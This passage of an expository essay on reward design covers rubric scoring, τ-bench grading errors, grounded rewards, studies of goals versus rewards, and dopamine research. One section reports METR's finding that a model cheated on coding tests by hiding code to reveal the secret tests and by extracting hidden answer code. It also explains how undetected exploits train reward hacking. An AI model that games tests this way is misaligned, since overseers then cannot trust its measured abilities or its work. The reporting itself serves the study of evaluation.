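Here $c_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight. Suppose the rubric gives 5 points for saying when to see a doctor, 3 for explaining how to rest the ankle, and 3 for using plain language. An answer that only says when to see a doctor scores 0.45, and an answer that meets only the other two criteria scores 0.55. If saying when to see a doctor is worth 8 points instead, the scores are 0.57 and 0.43, and the first answer wins. The ranking therefore depends on a weight that the rubric's writer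 has to choose.

Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models this way on medical and scientific questions, with rubrics that a language model wrote using reference answers. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, their best method scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's single overall rating without a rubric. HealthBench also uses rubrics, written by doctors, so the training reward and the test result were both rubric scores. This is good evidence that training with rubrics helps a model meet doctors' criteria, but weaker evidence that patients would benefit.

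People can read rubrics, which gives them one clear advantage over a reward model. A doctor who thinks 5 points is too few for the warning can say so, but nobody can find the seven-to-one ratio between spelling and connections by looking at a reward model's network.

### Changing a booking in τ-bench

τ-bench, first released in 2024, tests agents on customer service for an imaginary airline and an imaginary shop. A language model plays the customer from a script. The agent talks to the customer, looks things up and changes the company's database, and it has to follow a written policy. Researchers also use the benchmark to test agents trained by reinforcement learning, as in *MUA-RL* (2025).

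In one airline task, a customer called Mohamed has a reservation for himself, Raj and Liam. He wants to change it to the cheapest business-class round trip from New York to San Francisco, on the same dates. He wants to pay with certificates (a kind of voucher) as far as possible, then with gift cards, and to put the rest on his credit card. These parts of the policy matter most:

- The agent can't change the flights on a basic economy ticket, which is what Mohamed has, so it has to cancel the reservation and make a new one.
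- It may cancel only after confirming that the reservation qualifies, for example because the customer made it within the past 24 hours, and that the customer agrees.
- A booking can use at most one certificate, one credit card and three gift cards.

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, list the benchmark's original reference answer, which leaves the database like this:

| Record | Reference |
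|---|---|
| Old reservation | Cancelled |
| New reservation | Business class, with one flight on 26 May and two on 28 May |
| Passengers | Mohamed, Raj and Liam |
| Payment | $500 certificate, $198 and $129 from gift cards, $1,786 by credit card |
| Checked bags | 0 |
| Insurance | None |

When the conversation ends, the grader runs the reference actions on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left. The score is 1 if the two match exactly and the agent has told the customer any figures the task requires. Otherwise, the score is 0.

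If the agent books the right flights but forgets the smaller gift card and charges $1,915 to the credit card, it scores 0. It would also score 0 if it cancelled the old reservation and never made a new one, leaving three people without a flight, though Mohamed would mind that failure far more. An agent that booked and paid correctly but made him wait through twenty pointless searches would still score 1, because searches don't change the database.

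A designer could give partial credit for each correct record, but would then have to decide how bad a forgotten gift card is compared with a missing flight. The exact comparison avoids that decision by treating all errors as equally bad. This is often good enough for comparing agents that make similar mistakes, but it gives an airline very little help in choosing between two agents that both fail.

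Someone also has to decide how to combine the 0s and 1s. Besides the average, τ-bench reports pass^k, which systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* defines as the probability that an agent succeeds in all $k$ independent attempts at the same task. Suppose one agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, and another always succeeds on 70% of the tasks and never on the rest. The first agent has the higher average, but with $k$ at 4 it scores 41% and the second scores 70%. An airline that could send the difficult requests to its staff might well prefer the second agent.

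### Errors in the reference answers

The reference for Mohamed's task was too strict. Bags within the free allowance cost nothing, so an agent that adds some has followed the policy and charged him the right amount, but the original grader gave it a score of 0. Cuadron and colleagues changed the task to accept 0, 3, 6 or 9 bags.

Another reference was wrong. The policy lets the agent compensate a customer for a delay only after changing or cancelling the reservation. In one task the customer wanted neither, but the reference included a $150 certificate for him. An agent therefore scored 0 if it followed the policy and could score 1 only by breaking it. An agent trained on this task's reward would have learned to give away money against the airline's rules.

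Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such errors limited scores on the airline tasks to about 70%. They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions lacked necessary detail. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" while having two cards on file, and the benchmark would accept only one of them. They corrected the references, filled in the instructions, and ran three models on both versions:

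| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first. Each figure is an average of three runs. With only 50 tasks, the gaps in the original column amount to one to three tasks each, so the original order may have been partly luck. The improvements are too large to be luck, but they don't all come from fixing wrong references, because clearer instructions also made the tasks easier.

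Other researchers have accepted the criticism. Princeton's agent-ranking page, *Benchmark*, keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks and omits the rest for faults such as wrong passenger details and requests that refer to past dates. The project's own page, *tau2 bench*, lists more than 75 corrections in τ³-bench, the version released in March 2026, and credits the analysis by Cuadron and colleagues.

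The basic method is still in use. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes a new benchmark with databases for ten kinds of service. Its builders run every reference sequence and keep a task only if the final database exactly matches the target. This check catches impossible reference sequences, but it wouldn't detect that a different booking would be just as good.

Most of these faults have a definite fix. Anyone can correct a wrong passenger name, and a grader can accept several bookings if several comply with the policy. But "the credit card" has no correct reading until the customer picks a card. The benchmark's designers picked one for the customer, and an agent that guessed the other scored 0.

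### The case that signals are everywhere

Silver and Sutton think the field relies too much on graders like these, especially human judges. Usually, an expert rates an agent's advice before anyone has acted on it, which they call *prejudgement*. An agent trained this way can't discover a better strategy if the experts underrate it. They want *grounded* rewards, which come from what happens afterwards. A person can still provide the signal. For instance, someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it tasted good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

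"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that reward signals are plentiful. Its examples include cost, error rates, hunger, productivity, profit, sales, exam results, likes, income, pain, speed and energy consumption. A health assistant could use resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity levels. A science agent could use carbon dioxide measurements when working on global warming, or tensile strength when looking for a tougher material. All of these are already measured or readily could be.

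This is a strong reply to the claim that everyday tasks offer nothing to learn from. The traveller's gate scanner, the accountant's salary and the taxi's trip time are all signals of this kind. Training on outcomes would also correct the reward model that gave more weight to spelling than to flight connections, because travellers know when they have missed a connecting flight.

Silver and Sutton recognise that a general assistant can't maximise one fixed signal for everybody, so they propose that the user guide the choice. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and produce a single reward. For "improve my fitness", the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. For "help me learn Spanish", it might be the user's exam results. The user would occasionally report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust which signals it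 used and how it combined them, so a little human feedback could direct a great deal of learning from measurements.

### Choosing and weighting the signals

However, choosing and weighting the signals is the step in dispute. The list of signals also doesn't specify whether higher or lower values are better. People usually want less hunger and more income, but a runner may want to cover more distance and a commuter less.

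Suppose someone asks for help with fitness, and the assistant considers two programmes:

| Programme | Fall in resting heart rate | Change in sleep per night | Extra steps per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running before work | 6 beats per minute | −20 minutes | 3,000 |
| Evening walks | 2 beats per minute | +30 minutes | 1,000 |

If one beat, ten minutes of sleep and a thousand steps each count for 1 point, running scores 7 and walking scores 6. If ten minutes of sleep counts for 2 points instead, walking scores 9 and running scores 5. A watch can record everything in the table, but not whether the user cares more about sleep than about the other measures.

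Silver and Sutton answer that the user's feedback would settle this. A user who chose running and felt exhausted would say so, and the network would give sleep more weight. This design is sensible, and it is easier than asking her for weights at the start, when she may not know them. Feedback can also correct a badly chosen signal. If she wants Spanish in order to talk to her grandmother, and passes the exam but still can't follow a phone call, her complaint could move the reward from exam results to conversations.

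But her satisfaction then determines how much each measurement counts, as the weights did before. Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that the feedback can be viewed as a single reward that forms the agent's overall objective, with the measurements as a means to it. A designer still has to decide when to ask her and how much each answer counts, because she may be miserable after a week of early runs and delighted after six months. Satisfaction is also an imperfect measure, as with the graduates described earlier who found better-paid jobs but liked them less.

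The proposal also depends on someone noticing a bad reward before it does much harm. In Silver and Sutton's example, people could change the reward of an agent told to maximise paperclips when they became concerned, well before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people adjust the goals they set each other, and admit that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". Correction works best when mistakes are easy to see and do little harm. Even in τ-bench, where anyone could compare the references with the policy and many developers used the scores, wrong references remained for more than a year.

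An undated blog post, *Experience Is More Than Reward*, accepts that signals from real outcomes reveal errors that imitation can't, but argues that people learn a great deal from one another through language. A Spanish teacher who explains why an answer was wrong gives the student more information than the mark does. This argument is more about how agents should learn than about whether a task has a reward, since the mark could still be used to rank the results.

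### When cheating counts as success

Even with code, it is not always obvious whether an agent has succeeded, as METR (2026), which tests AI models, found when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. The test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

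METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

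Suppose the model makes ten attempts at one task. It succeeds honestly in four, fails honestly in three, and cheats its way to a pass in the other three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if METR discards those attempts. So the model falls short of the 50% mark under one rule and passes it under the other two. Over the whole set of tasks, the choice made an enormous difference:

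| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a figure roughly level with that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer points out. The most generous rule gives 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Discarding cheating attempts left it without data on several of the long tasks that matter most, and 270 hours is far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably.

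Counting cheating as failure is clearly right for someone who wants working software, because a program that copies the expected answer is useless on the next problem. It is less clearly right for estimating what the model *could* do, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the attempt seems fairer, but can also skew the estimate if the model tends to cheat on the tasks it finds hardest. Counting cheating as success mostly measures skill at passing tests, which might be what a security team wants to know.

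The same decision affects training. If the grader gives 1 for passing the tests and doesn't detect the exploit, the model learns to use it, much as the program in the boat race learned to circle for points. To prevent this, a developer first has to say what isn't allowed. Hardly anyone would defend extracting the answer, but other cases depend on the instructions. A programmer who looks up a published solution may be saving time at work or cheating in an exam. METR believes that the wording of its tasks can affect how often models cheat.

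To judge the model's abilities, METR had to look beyond its own measurement to other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software and research. That is a good reason to doubt the 270-hour figure, but it doesn't show whether 11 or 71 hours is more accurate.

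## How people write tasks as scores and learn from goals

Specialists wrote τ-bench's reference answers and still marked some correct work as wrong. Most people who want something from a machine have never written a grader or a reward. Researchers often assume that these people can state a goal, meaning a condition that should hold at the end, but that rewards are best left to engineers. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested that assumption in *Goals vs. Rewards*.

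### Instructions for a suitcase robot

Fifteen people recruited online watched videos of three simulated machines: a robot that carries a suitcase, an arm that stacks blocks, and a self-driving car that has to charge its battery and deliver a passenger. For each video, they had to specify an objective that would make the machine behave as shown, once as a goal and once as a reward.

To state a goal, participants chose which of six or seven facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", should be true at the end. To write a reward, they filled in a table of scores for taking a particular action while a particular fact was true. For example, the robot might get 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. Rani and colleagues compared each goal with the correct list of facts. For each reward, they calculated which behaviour would earn the most points and compared it with the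 video.

| Version of the study | Attempts of each kind | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original videos | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| Clearer videos, five new people | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| Suitcase task only, scores for facts without actions | 15 | 67% | 67% |

Rani and colleagues had expected goals to be easier to get right than rewards. In the first version, rewards did much better, although people found them harder to write. Rewards took 1.8 times as long to write, and participants rated the workload at 12.7 out of 20, against 9.4 for goals. When asked to compare the two, 87% found goals easier.

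The most common mistake in the goals was to include facts that were true only partway through the task. The robot picks up the suitcase, carries it across the room and puts it down. Many participants listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" along with the suitcase's final position, but the robot can't be holding a suitcase that it has put down, so no plan could achieve the goal. The clearer videos marked each fact that stopped being true, and most people then got the goal right. The remaining gap between 73% and 67% is a single answer, since there were only 15 attempts of each kind.

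A reward can include intermediate steps without contradiction, because the robot can earn points for picking up the suitcase without having to hold it for ever. But it may then collect those points over and over, as the boat did with its targets. Suppose picking up the suitcase earns 10 points, delivering it four steps later earns 50 and ends the task, and γ is 0.9. Doing the job properly has a return of 43, but repeatedly picking up the suitcase and putting it down for ever, if the robot can do that, has a return of 53. Rani and colleagues note that the machines in their study couldn't get stuck in loops and that nothing in the tasks happened by chance, so the study left out two of the main ways rewards go wrong.

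The marking also favoured rewards slightly. A reward counted as correct if the behaviour in the video was one of the best available, even if others were equally good. A table full of zeros would count as correct, because every behaviour ties for best. About 9% of the rewards in the first version were correct but made other behaviours equally good. Without them, 38% were correct, still about twice the figure for goals.

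Rani and colleagues also give a method for turning any correct goal into a reward, which awards points for each fact in the goal that is true when the machine ends the task. This doesn't always work, because the points for separate facts add up. Suppose the goal is for the suitcase to be at the desk and the robot at its charger, each worth 1 point. The robot starts at the charger, and delivering the suitcase and returning takes eight steps. With γ at 0.9, that earns 2 × 0.9⁸, or 0.86, while ending the task immediately earns 1. As with the runner who wanted to finish a marathon uninjured, the two facts should count only together, and a table with a separate score for each can't represent that.

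The video showed the participants the behaviour to describe, so they didn't have to decide what they wanted or know how many minutes' delay a scratched suitcase was worth. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that ordinary people can use numbers to describe a fixed behaviour in a small, predictable world, but no evidence that they have numbers in mind when they ask for something.

### Experts and the hungry agent

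In the reverse task, another 15 people saw a goal or a reward and picked which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards, which suggests that people can predict behaviour from a reward about as well as from a goal. Experts do much worse when the task is less predictable.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched reinforcement learning experts design rewards. The experts typically worked by trial and error, which risks fitting the reward to one learning algorithm, as it does in driving. They also tended to score each situation by how good it seemed in itself, although the program maximises the total reward over time.

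*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of a small game called Hungry-Thirsty as its test task. The game takes place on a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The aim is to be hungry for as few of the 200 steps as possible.

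This aim already determines a reward: 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for the rest. Designers add a penalty for thirst to help the program learn, and it seems sensible to make thirst worse than hunger, since a thirsty agent can't eat. Suppose one agent goes back and forth between food and water while another stays by the water and never eats:

| Agent | Hungry steps | Thirsty steps | Return at −1 for each | Return at −1 for hunger, −2 for thirst |
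|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes back and forth | 130 | 75 | −205 | −280 |
| Stays by the water | 200 | 20 | −220 | −240 |

The agent that eats scores higher when hunger and thirst carry equal penalties, but the agent that starves scores higher if the penalty for thirst is twice as large. Each penalty looks reasonable on its own, and a designer can't easily tell which agent will score higher without working out how many steps each would spend in each condition.

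### A score for the reward itself

Muslimani and colleagues propose a way to check a reward before training anything on it. A person ranks several courses of events, or gambles between them, and the designer ranks the same ones by their returns. A formula then measures how well the two rankings agree:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's. Perfect agreement gives 1 and complete reversal gives −1.

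In their driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. A trip with a 10% risk of crashing averages 4, so it ranks above staying parked under this reward, although most people would rather stay parked. The four options make six pairs, and the reward's ranking matches people's on five, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

The score counts every disagreement equally. Suppose the designer changes only the return for staying parked, from 0 to 11. The new reward ranks parking above the risky trip, as the person does, but it also wrongly ranks parking above a safe trip. There is still one disagreement in six, so the score is still 0.67. But the original reward would produce a car that takes too many risks, while the new one would produce a car that stays parked, so a designer would need to check which pairs were wrong as well as the score.

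Muslimani and colleagues tested the method with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. The participants read a ranking of 12 courses of events in Hungry-Thirsty, which the researchers said came from a domain expert, and then chose between pairs of rewards. A choice counted as successful if programs trained on the chosen reward did better than those trained on the other.

| What participants saw | Successful choices | Workload (1 to 7) |
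|---|---|---|
| The two rewards | 65% | 3.19 |
| The rewards and their agreement scores | 93% | 1.96 |
| The rewards, their scores and a picture of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Given only the rewards, 55% of the participants did no better than chance. One complained that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen."

The score clearly helped, but Muslimani and colleagues generated the study's ranking from the number of steps without hunger, the same quantity they used to judge the results, rather than getting it from a human expert. The participants were therefore matching rewards to a measure that already existed. A traveller or a job seeker would have to supply the ranking herself, and she might be unsure about the pairs that matter most. A designer can use the method to check whether a reward fits someone's preferences, so its usefulness depends on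 how well that person can state them.

### Dopamine and surprise

People write scores for machines to learn from, but they also learn by trial and error themselves. If their brains turn every goal into a number in order to learn, then everyday tasks might come with a reward after all, produced in the brain of the person doing the task.

The best-known evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others. Many neuroscientists think these cells report a *reward prediction error*, the difference between how well things are going and how well the animal expected them to go. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, gives the standard formula from reinforcement learning, which in simpler notation is

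$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward, and $V(s)$ is the learner's forecast of the return from state $s$. Suppose a light comes on just before a thirsty monkey gets a drop of juice worth 1, and the delay is too short for discounting to matter. The first time, the monkey expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1. After many repetitions, the light raises the forecast from 0 to 1, so the light now produces the error, 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The juice no longer produces one, because 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't follow the light, the error is −1. Recordings from dopamine cells broadly match this pattern.

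The match is impressive, but the formula takes the reward $r_t$ as given. It describes how a brain could use a reward but doesn't explain why juice is worth 1 or what finding a job is worth. In the laboratory, the experimenter makes sure the monkey is thirsty.

The cells' activity doesn't reflect value alone, either. *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards* reports recordings from 99 cells in two monkeys that were learning the value of new pictures. In the first 0.2 seconds after a picture appeared, the response depended on how new the picture was and never came to reflect its value. A later part of the response, starting at about 0.4 seconds, did come to reflect value. Reading a reward from these cells would therefore require knowing which part of the response to use.

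### How far from comfortable

Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, think the usual theory of reward leaves out the hard part, which is how animals assign value to what they experience. A video game awards points, but animals in nature get no score for their actions. They also don't seem to have a separate channel for reward, so they must work out for themselves what tasting an apple or feeling warm is worth. Juechems and Summerfield call this the *reward paradox*.

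One response is that evolution built the reward in. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for basic needs such as hunger. But a hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, and may be worth nothing to a committed vegetarian. Sutton and Barto's convention allows researchers to treat hunger as part of the environment, but Juechems and Summerfield find it hard to defend treating moods and moral beliefs the same way.

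Their alternative extends a theory of hunger and thirst. A person has a desired level, or *setpoint*, for each of several needs. If $\theta_i$ is the present level of need $i$ and $\theta_i^*$ is the desired one, a simple measure of how far she is from being comfortable is

$$D = \Big(\sum_i |\theta_i - \theta_i^*|^k\Big)^{1/k}$$

The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces $D$. With $k$ at 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose she is 3 units from her setpoint for food and 4 from her setpoint for water, so $D$ is 5. A glass of water and a sandwich each reduce one gap by 1 unit:

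| Her state | Reward for the water | Reward for the sandwich |
|---|---|---|
| Food gap 3, water gap 4 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Food gap 3, water gap 1 | 0.16 | 0.93 |

The same glass of water is worth nearly five times as much in the first state. The theory explains this without any outside source of reward, and it explains why people like a mixture of goods. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people acquire further setpoints for things such as financial security, health and moral worth. A student who wants to become a lawyer would first set that as her goal, then look for actions that bring her closer to it, without comparing every possible career.

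Taxi drivers seem to be an example. Some research finds that they work until they reach a target income and then go home, even on days when customers are plentiful. Someone maximising income would keep working on those days. Juechems and Summerfield admit that setpoints don't explain everything, since animals keep eating after experimenters put food directly into their stomachs, and people eat dessert when they are full.

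In an experiment by Juechems and colleagues, participants stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and their earnings depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. With two lions and six elephants, they earned 2 units. In brain scans, activity in one region tracked how far a choice restored the balance, and activity in another tracked how unbalanced the zoo was. This fits the theory, but the experimenters had decided that one lion should balance one elephant.

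The choice of scale also matters outside the zoo. The table above treats one unit of hunger as equal to one unit of thirst, and a different scale could reverse the rewards in its first row. Evolution may have set the scale for food and water, because animals that got it badly wrong died. Nothing similar fixes how much professional status makes up for a unit of moral worth. Juechems and Summerfield's theory still ends in a single number, the change in $D$, so it has to specify that trade-off, which the accountant with two job offers could not settle.

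### A picture that counts as a reward for one trial

Setpoints such as health could take years to form, but people can adopt a goal in seconds. *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals* (McDougle, Ballard and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the brain treats such a goal as a reward. The goals were fractals, intricate abstract patterns that participants had never seen. Each fractal served as the goal once and never appeared again, so participants had no chance to associate it with food or money.

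People still learned from these images, much as they learn from points. Brain imaging showed reward-like responses to them in circuits that receive dopamine. McDougle and colleagues also found signs that the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and control, helped shape those responses. Apparently, a few seconds after a person is told that one meaningless picture is good and another isn't, her brain can respond to the first as it would to a reward.

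This is the strongest evidence that a goal can acquire a reward inside the person, but it has more than one explanation. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, points out that someone who follows a psychologist's instructions may not value the outcome for its own sake. She may want to feel capable, avoid boredom or please the experimenter. The fractal, like the gate scanner's beep, would then be a welcome sign of something else she wants.

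Experiments on rats can distinguish these possibilities. In one that Rigoli describes, Parkinson and colleagues (2005) taught rats that a signal meant sugar water, then put them off the sugar water by pairing it with a drug that made them ill. The rats still pressed a lever to get the signal. They had come to want it for itself, not just for the sugar. Researchers could run a similar test with fractals by giving people a reason to stop caring about the experiment and checking whether they still worked for the picture.

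### Why points are easier to learn from

People learn less well from pictures that stand for a goal than from points, according to *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026). Participants had to learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a right answer produced "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In others, the screen first showed two fractals labelled "Goal" and "Nongoal", and the participant's answer then produced one of them. Both kinds of feedback showed only whether the answer was right, so the difference in learning suggests that turning a goal into a reward takes mental effort.

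In the first experiment, 54 people learned better from points than from fractals, even when the same fractal was the goal throughout a block. The gap in accuracy was probably 3 to 10 percentage points. It grew as Molinaro and Collins raised the number of goal fractals per block from one to four, although only one mattered on any trial. Participants recognised the goal pictures about as well as they recognised "+1", so they weren't simply failing to notice when they had succeeded.

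Molinaro and Collins explain this by the limits of *working memory*, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. At first she has to remember the goal and compare each outcome with it, which leaves less capacity for learning the keys. With practice, she may find a simpler rule, such as "all the goal pictures are purple", which Molinaro and Collins call a *compressed reward function*. Once the rule is in long-term memory, she can apply it without effort.

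Their second experiment tested this with coloured shapes, again with about 50 people. Each block had four goal shapes and four others. In some blocks, a single feature distinguished the goals from the other shapes, such as every goal being filled. In other blocks, participants had to consider colour, shape and filling together. They saw each goal equally often in both kinds of block but learned better when a simple rule was available, by between 3 and 13 percentage points. In a further experiment, seeing the goal pictures more often didn't help by itself.

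To locate the difficulty, Molinaro and Collins fitted a learning model to the answers. Molinaro and Collins (2025) give its main rule in an earlier version of the paper:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

$Q$ is the estimated value of pressing a key for a given picture, $r$ is 1 or 0, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With three keys, $Q$ starts at one third. After three right answers, it reaches 0.92 if $\alpha$ is 0.5, but only 0.77 if $\alpha$ is 0.3. The model fitted best when $\alpha$ had separate values for points and goals. A version in which people chose more carelessly in the goal blocks fitted less well.

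Participants also had to press a separate key to "collect" each good outcome. Each participant tended to learn better in the conditions where she collected faster. This fits the idea that judging an outcome uses capacity needed for learning. Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that better learning could instead explain the faster collecting, since someone who has learned the right keys expects good outcomes and is ready to collect them. All the participants were students at one university, and the researchers excluded 20 of the 71 in the second experiment, mostly as a precaution against inattention.

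The advantage of points doesn't make them natural rewards. Someone who had never played a game or sat a test might find "+1" as meaningless as a fractal, but the students had been using scores since childhood. When Molinaro and Collins kept the same fractals as goals for a whole session, people eventually learned from them about as well as from points, and came to prefer them to the other fractals.

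Compressing a goal can also lose part of it. Molinaro and Collins connect this loss with *value capture*, philosophers' term for coming to pursue a simple measure in place of the richer value it stood for. For example, someone who wants to be healthy may start aiming for 10,000 steps a day because steps are easy to count, and then walk on an injured ankle to reach the target. Designers make the same mistake when they reward an assistant for steps, but in this example the person set the target themselves.

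### Choosing what to want

In all these experiments, someone else chose the goal. Gershman asks how people choose their own. In his model, the agent picks a goal state $g$, then gives itself a reward of 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. He calls the agent's way of choosing between goals a *subjective function* because it depends on the agent's own condition.

It can't simply be the expected reward, or the agent would keep choosing whichever goal was nearest. Gershman proposes that it should choose goals that will turn out better than it expects. Formally, it maximises the expected sum of its prediction errors. Written out, each forecast appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so nearly everything cancels:

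$$U_g(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \delta_t\right] = V_g(s) - \hat V_g(s)$$

$V_g(s)$ is the return the agent will really get from pursuing the goal, and $\hat V_g(s)$ is its present forecast, which the calculation holds fixed. Suppose someone has a free evening:

| Goal | Real value | Her forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie her shoelaces | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Finish a hard crossword | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
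| Prove a famous conjecture | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She chooses the crossword. Once she can reliably finish crosswords like it, her forecast rises to match her results, the difference between them falls to zero, and she moves on. She can't cheat by declaring everything wonderful, because she would then expect everything to be wonderful and nothing would surprise her.

Gershman gathers evidence that people behave somewhat like this. Chu and Schulz (2023) asked four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil from a wall, and most took one within easy reach. When the researchers suggested making a game of it, the children tended to jump for the high ones. People also get used to good fortune. In a gambling experiment, people's reported happiness depended strongly on recent prediction errors.

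Gershman partly recognises a gap in his proposal. To choose the crossword, she must know that her forecast of 0.20 is too low, but if she knew that, she could correct it. Gershman says the agent has to anticipate which goals will bring pleasant surprises, and that the framework isn't yet a practical algorithm. The basic model also gives every completed goal a reward of 1, so finishing a crossword earns as much as finishing a degree, which can't be how most people see them. He notes that the agent could choose weights on several features instead of a single goal state, but it would still need a way to choose those weights.

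### A number in the brain or in the model

All this could mean that the brain computes a single number for whatever goal a person adopts. It could also mean that people pursue goals in some other way and the number is only part of how researchers describe them, just as equations describe a planet's orbit without the planet solving them.

How well a model fits people's choices can't settle the matter. Gershman points out that any model in which the agent chooses its own reward can be rewritten as an ordinary model with a fixed reward by including the agent's condition in the state. Both versions predict the same behaviour, even though the reward changes in only one of them. Similarly, the utility theorem supplies numbers for anyone with consistent preferences, whatever is going on in her head.

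Evidence from the brain is more useful, and it somewhat supports the first reading. McDougle and colleagues found reward-like responses to pictures that had been meaningless moments before. Juechems and Summerfield doubt that value is a single quantity, but they cite recordings from brain cells whose activity reflected how much an animal valued a drink, whichever juice it was. The results on compression also lend some support, because people learned more slowly when the reward was harder to work out, which would be odd if the reward existed only in the researchers' model.

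So people probably do produce some internal signal of success, at least for simple goals in a laboratory. But in the fractal experiments each outcome was either the goal or not the goal, so a signal with two values would explain the results. A signal like that is enough to learn which key to press, but deciding when to leave for the airport requires judging how much worse it is to miss the plane than to wait an hour at the gate.

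An experiment could look for the graded version by giving people a goal with several degrees of success, measuring the brain's response to each, and then offering gambles between them. Suppose the response to a partial success was 88% of the way from the response to failure to the response to full success. If the person was indifferent between that partial success and a gamble with an 88% chance of full success and a 12% chance of failure, the brain's response would serve the same purpose as the traveller's $M$. If the responses didn't predict people's choices about the gambles, the number that guides learning would be different from the one a designer needs.

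Even a good match wouldn't help people who haven't chosen a goal. The participants' brains could respond to a fractal because someone had just told them which one was the goal. The accountant with two job offers is still deciding what to aim for. If she chooses the hospice, her brain may well start to treat a letter from it as a reward, but she wanted help with the decision.
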